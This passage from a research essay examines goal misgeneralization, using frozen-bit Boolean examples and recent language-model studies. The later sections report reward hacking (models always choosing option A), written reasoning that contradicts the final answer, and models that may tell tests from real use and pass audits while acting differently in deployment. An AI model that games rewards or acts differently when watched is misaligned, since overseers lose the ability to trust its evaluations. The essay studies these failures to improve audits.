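Degree is also only one measure of simplicity. Abbe and colleagues give an example with one pointer bit and two windows, where the intended rule outputs the parity of the window the pointer selects. Freezing a bit in the first window produces a shortcut that copies a single bit from that window but still computes the parity of the second. The shortcut has less weight at high degree but takes longer to describe, because it treats the windows differently. A learner biased toward short descriptions might learn the intended rule instead.

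### What output tests can miss

If two functions agree on the seen domain, no statistic calculated from their outputs there can separate them. In the frozen-bit example, the intended function and the shortcut both have a correlation of 1 with x₂ and with x₁x₂ on the seen half, and their accuracy, loss and confidence are identical. An audit therefore has to use unseen inputs, which are easy to make from bits but can be hard to make for a network that processes photographs or acts in the world.

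Rare mistakes are hard to find even when testers can run the network on any input. Suppose a network with 50 input bits follows the intended rule except when 20 particular bits are all −1. That happens on about one input in a million, so no coefficient differs from the intended rule's by more than 0.000002. Estimating a coefficient with a typical sampling error that small would take about 275 billion runs. Checking random inputs for wrong answers takes fewer runs, about 5 million for a 99% chance of finding one. If the designers know that those 20 bits are never all −1 in training, they can test that case directly with one run.

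Researchers may not know which constraints their dataset satisfies, because constraints are easy to find only when they involve few bits. If 10,000 random 50-bit examples never contain a certain combination of values for two bits, chance is not a plausible explanation. But there are about 10 trillion ways to choose ten bits and assign them values, and some 600 million of these combinations would be absent by chance alone, so a real constraint on ten bits would be hard to pick out.

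The list of constraints can also leave out information that the training labels provide. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, many of the cellular-automaton transformers recovered the hidden pattern from multi-step training. An audit based only on the visible one-step patterns would have predicted that they would fail.

The prediction also depends on the input encoding. Encoding two bits as x₀ and x₀x₁ instead of x₀ and x₁ gives XOR degree 1 and its usual shortcut degree 2, so the audit predicts that the network will learn XOR correctly despite the missing corner.

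Designers also need to know the intended function, which they rarely do for tasks such as recognising cows. Without it, they can still change a feature that was constant in training and ask people to judge the network's new answers, but they can't calculate in advance which changes matter.

If a network fails the audit, it does not compute the intended function. Passing is weaker evidence, since the network might follow a different shortcut that is also right on the chosen inputs. Sampling the rest of the unseen domain reduces that risk. Even a network that is right on every input may not reach its answers by the intended steps.

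### A frozen feature in language models

Language models can fail in much the same way as networks trained with a frozen bit. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) turned school maths problems into 1,266 multiple-choice training questions, all with option A as the correct answer. It then trained models on them by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, so always choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problems. It tested each model on 135 new questions, with the correct answers in random positions, to find out which rule the model had learned.

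The audit predicts that a model will always choose A, because a constant function has degree 0 however the question is encoded. Always choosing A would score about 25% on four shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 26% and chose A 99% of the time. The same model scored 67% after training on shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

Larger Qwen2.5 models, however, mostly continued to solve the problems. The shortcut fitted their training data just as well, so degree doesn't explain why they didn't adopt it. They may have kept solving the problems because they could already solve most of them, so a new rule would have helped little. The theorems about low degree concern networks that start from random or very small weights, not models that already have relevant skills. The Llama result shows that size is not the whole explanation either.

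Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway. Another language model, used as a judge, found that Qwen2.5-3B did this on 66% of the test questions, but an automatic comparison of the numbers found it on only 19%. The rate is therefore uncertain, though both methods found far fewer cases after training on shuffled options.

The habit also appeared on questions unlike those in training. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues then gave the affected models 200 more training steps with shuffled maths questions. Some recovered, but in two runs Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. Testing only on the original task could make a repair look more complete than it is.

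### A failure that low degree does not predict

Earlier training can make a model depend on a feature that the intended rule ignores. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built such a model from Gemma 3 1B. They fine-tuned it to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

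They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. The reward depended on the answer, not the character's name, but answers given as Alice earned more reward, and the model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions with label B, it fell from 40% to zero.

The low-degree audit would not have predicted this failure. The label has zero influence on the intended answer, so the lowest-degree fit ignores it too. Designers could have found the problem with a cruder test, by changing each feature that was constant in training, including those that should not matter, and checking whether the answers changed.

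Some features are hard to vary convincingly. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues marked questions with years. Training on questions from 2025 improved performance on that year but not on 2026 or 2027, and after further training on 2026, the model still failed on 2027. The paper also cites evidence that frontier models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. If a model's behaviour depends on that distinction, being in a test is a frozen feature of the audit, and the model could pass every test but behave differently in use.

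These failures show that misgeneralization can happen, but not how often it does. Barzdukas and colleagues do not expect their artificial examples to closely resemble natural failures, and they say the science of generalization in frontier models is still in its infancy.

### How far the analogy goes

Deployed models also provide evidence that training in one setting can affect behavior in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to rewards for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes.

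This looks a little like a network ignoring a frozen bit, since the habit spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. But the reward was faulty, so this is not a clear case of a model learning the wrong rule from correct feedback. The Decoder also attributes the spread to a feedback loop during training, which the theory of low-degree fits does not describe.

The multiple-choice experiment is closer to the Boolean case because every reward was correct. It supports the general claim that a model can learn a shortcut from a feature that never varies. It does not show that low degree determines which shortcut the model learns, since "always choose A" is simple by almost any measure. To separate the explanations, we would need a task on which low degree and, for example, short description length predict different answers. The relevant encoding is also unclear for a language model, which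 converts text into features it learned during earlier training.

Lintilhac and Shaikh suggest that their approach could also apply to formal languages and algorithmic tasks, and they use it to explain why writing out intermediate steps helps with high-degree functions. But their guarantee is for an idealised learner that finds flat solutions, and a language model trained in the usual way may not meet that condition.

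Researchers also disagree about how broad and stable such failures are in language models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many others. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it much more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to correct the models' behavior almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in the length of the training responses, which the experimenters had not accounted for. After they matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

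Langosco and colleagues argue that misgeneralization could be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because an agent can use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal. They also found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was not in its usual place. In Boolean tasks, the equivalent change is raising the minority fraction above zero.

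*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a more systematic remedy, training an agent to do well in the situations where it falls furthest short of the best achievable result. The method looked promising in early experiments but did not prevent every failure. Designers could similarly add the inputs that expose a shortcut to the training data. Those inputs would then be part of the seen domain, so the next audit would need a new list of constraints and new test inputs.
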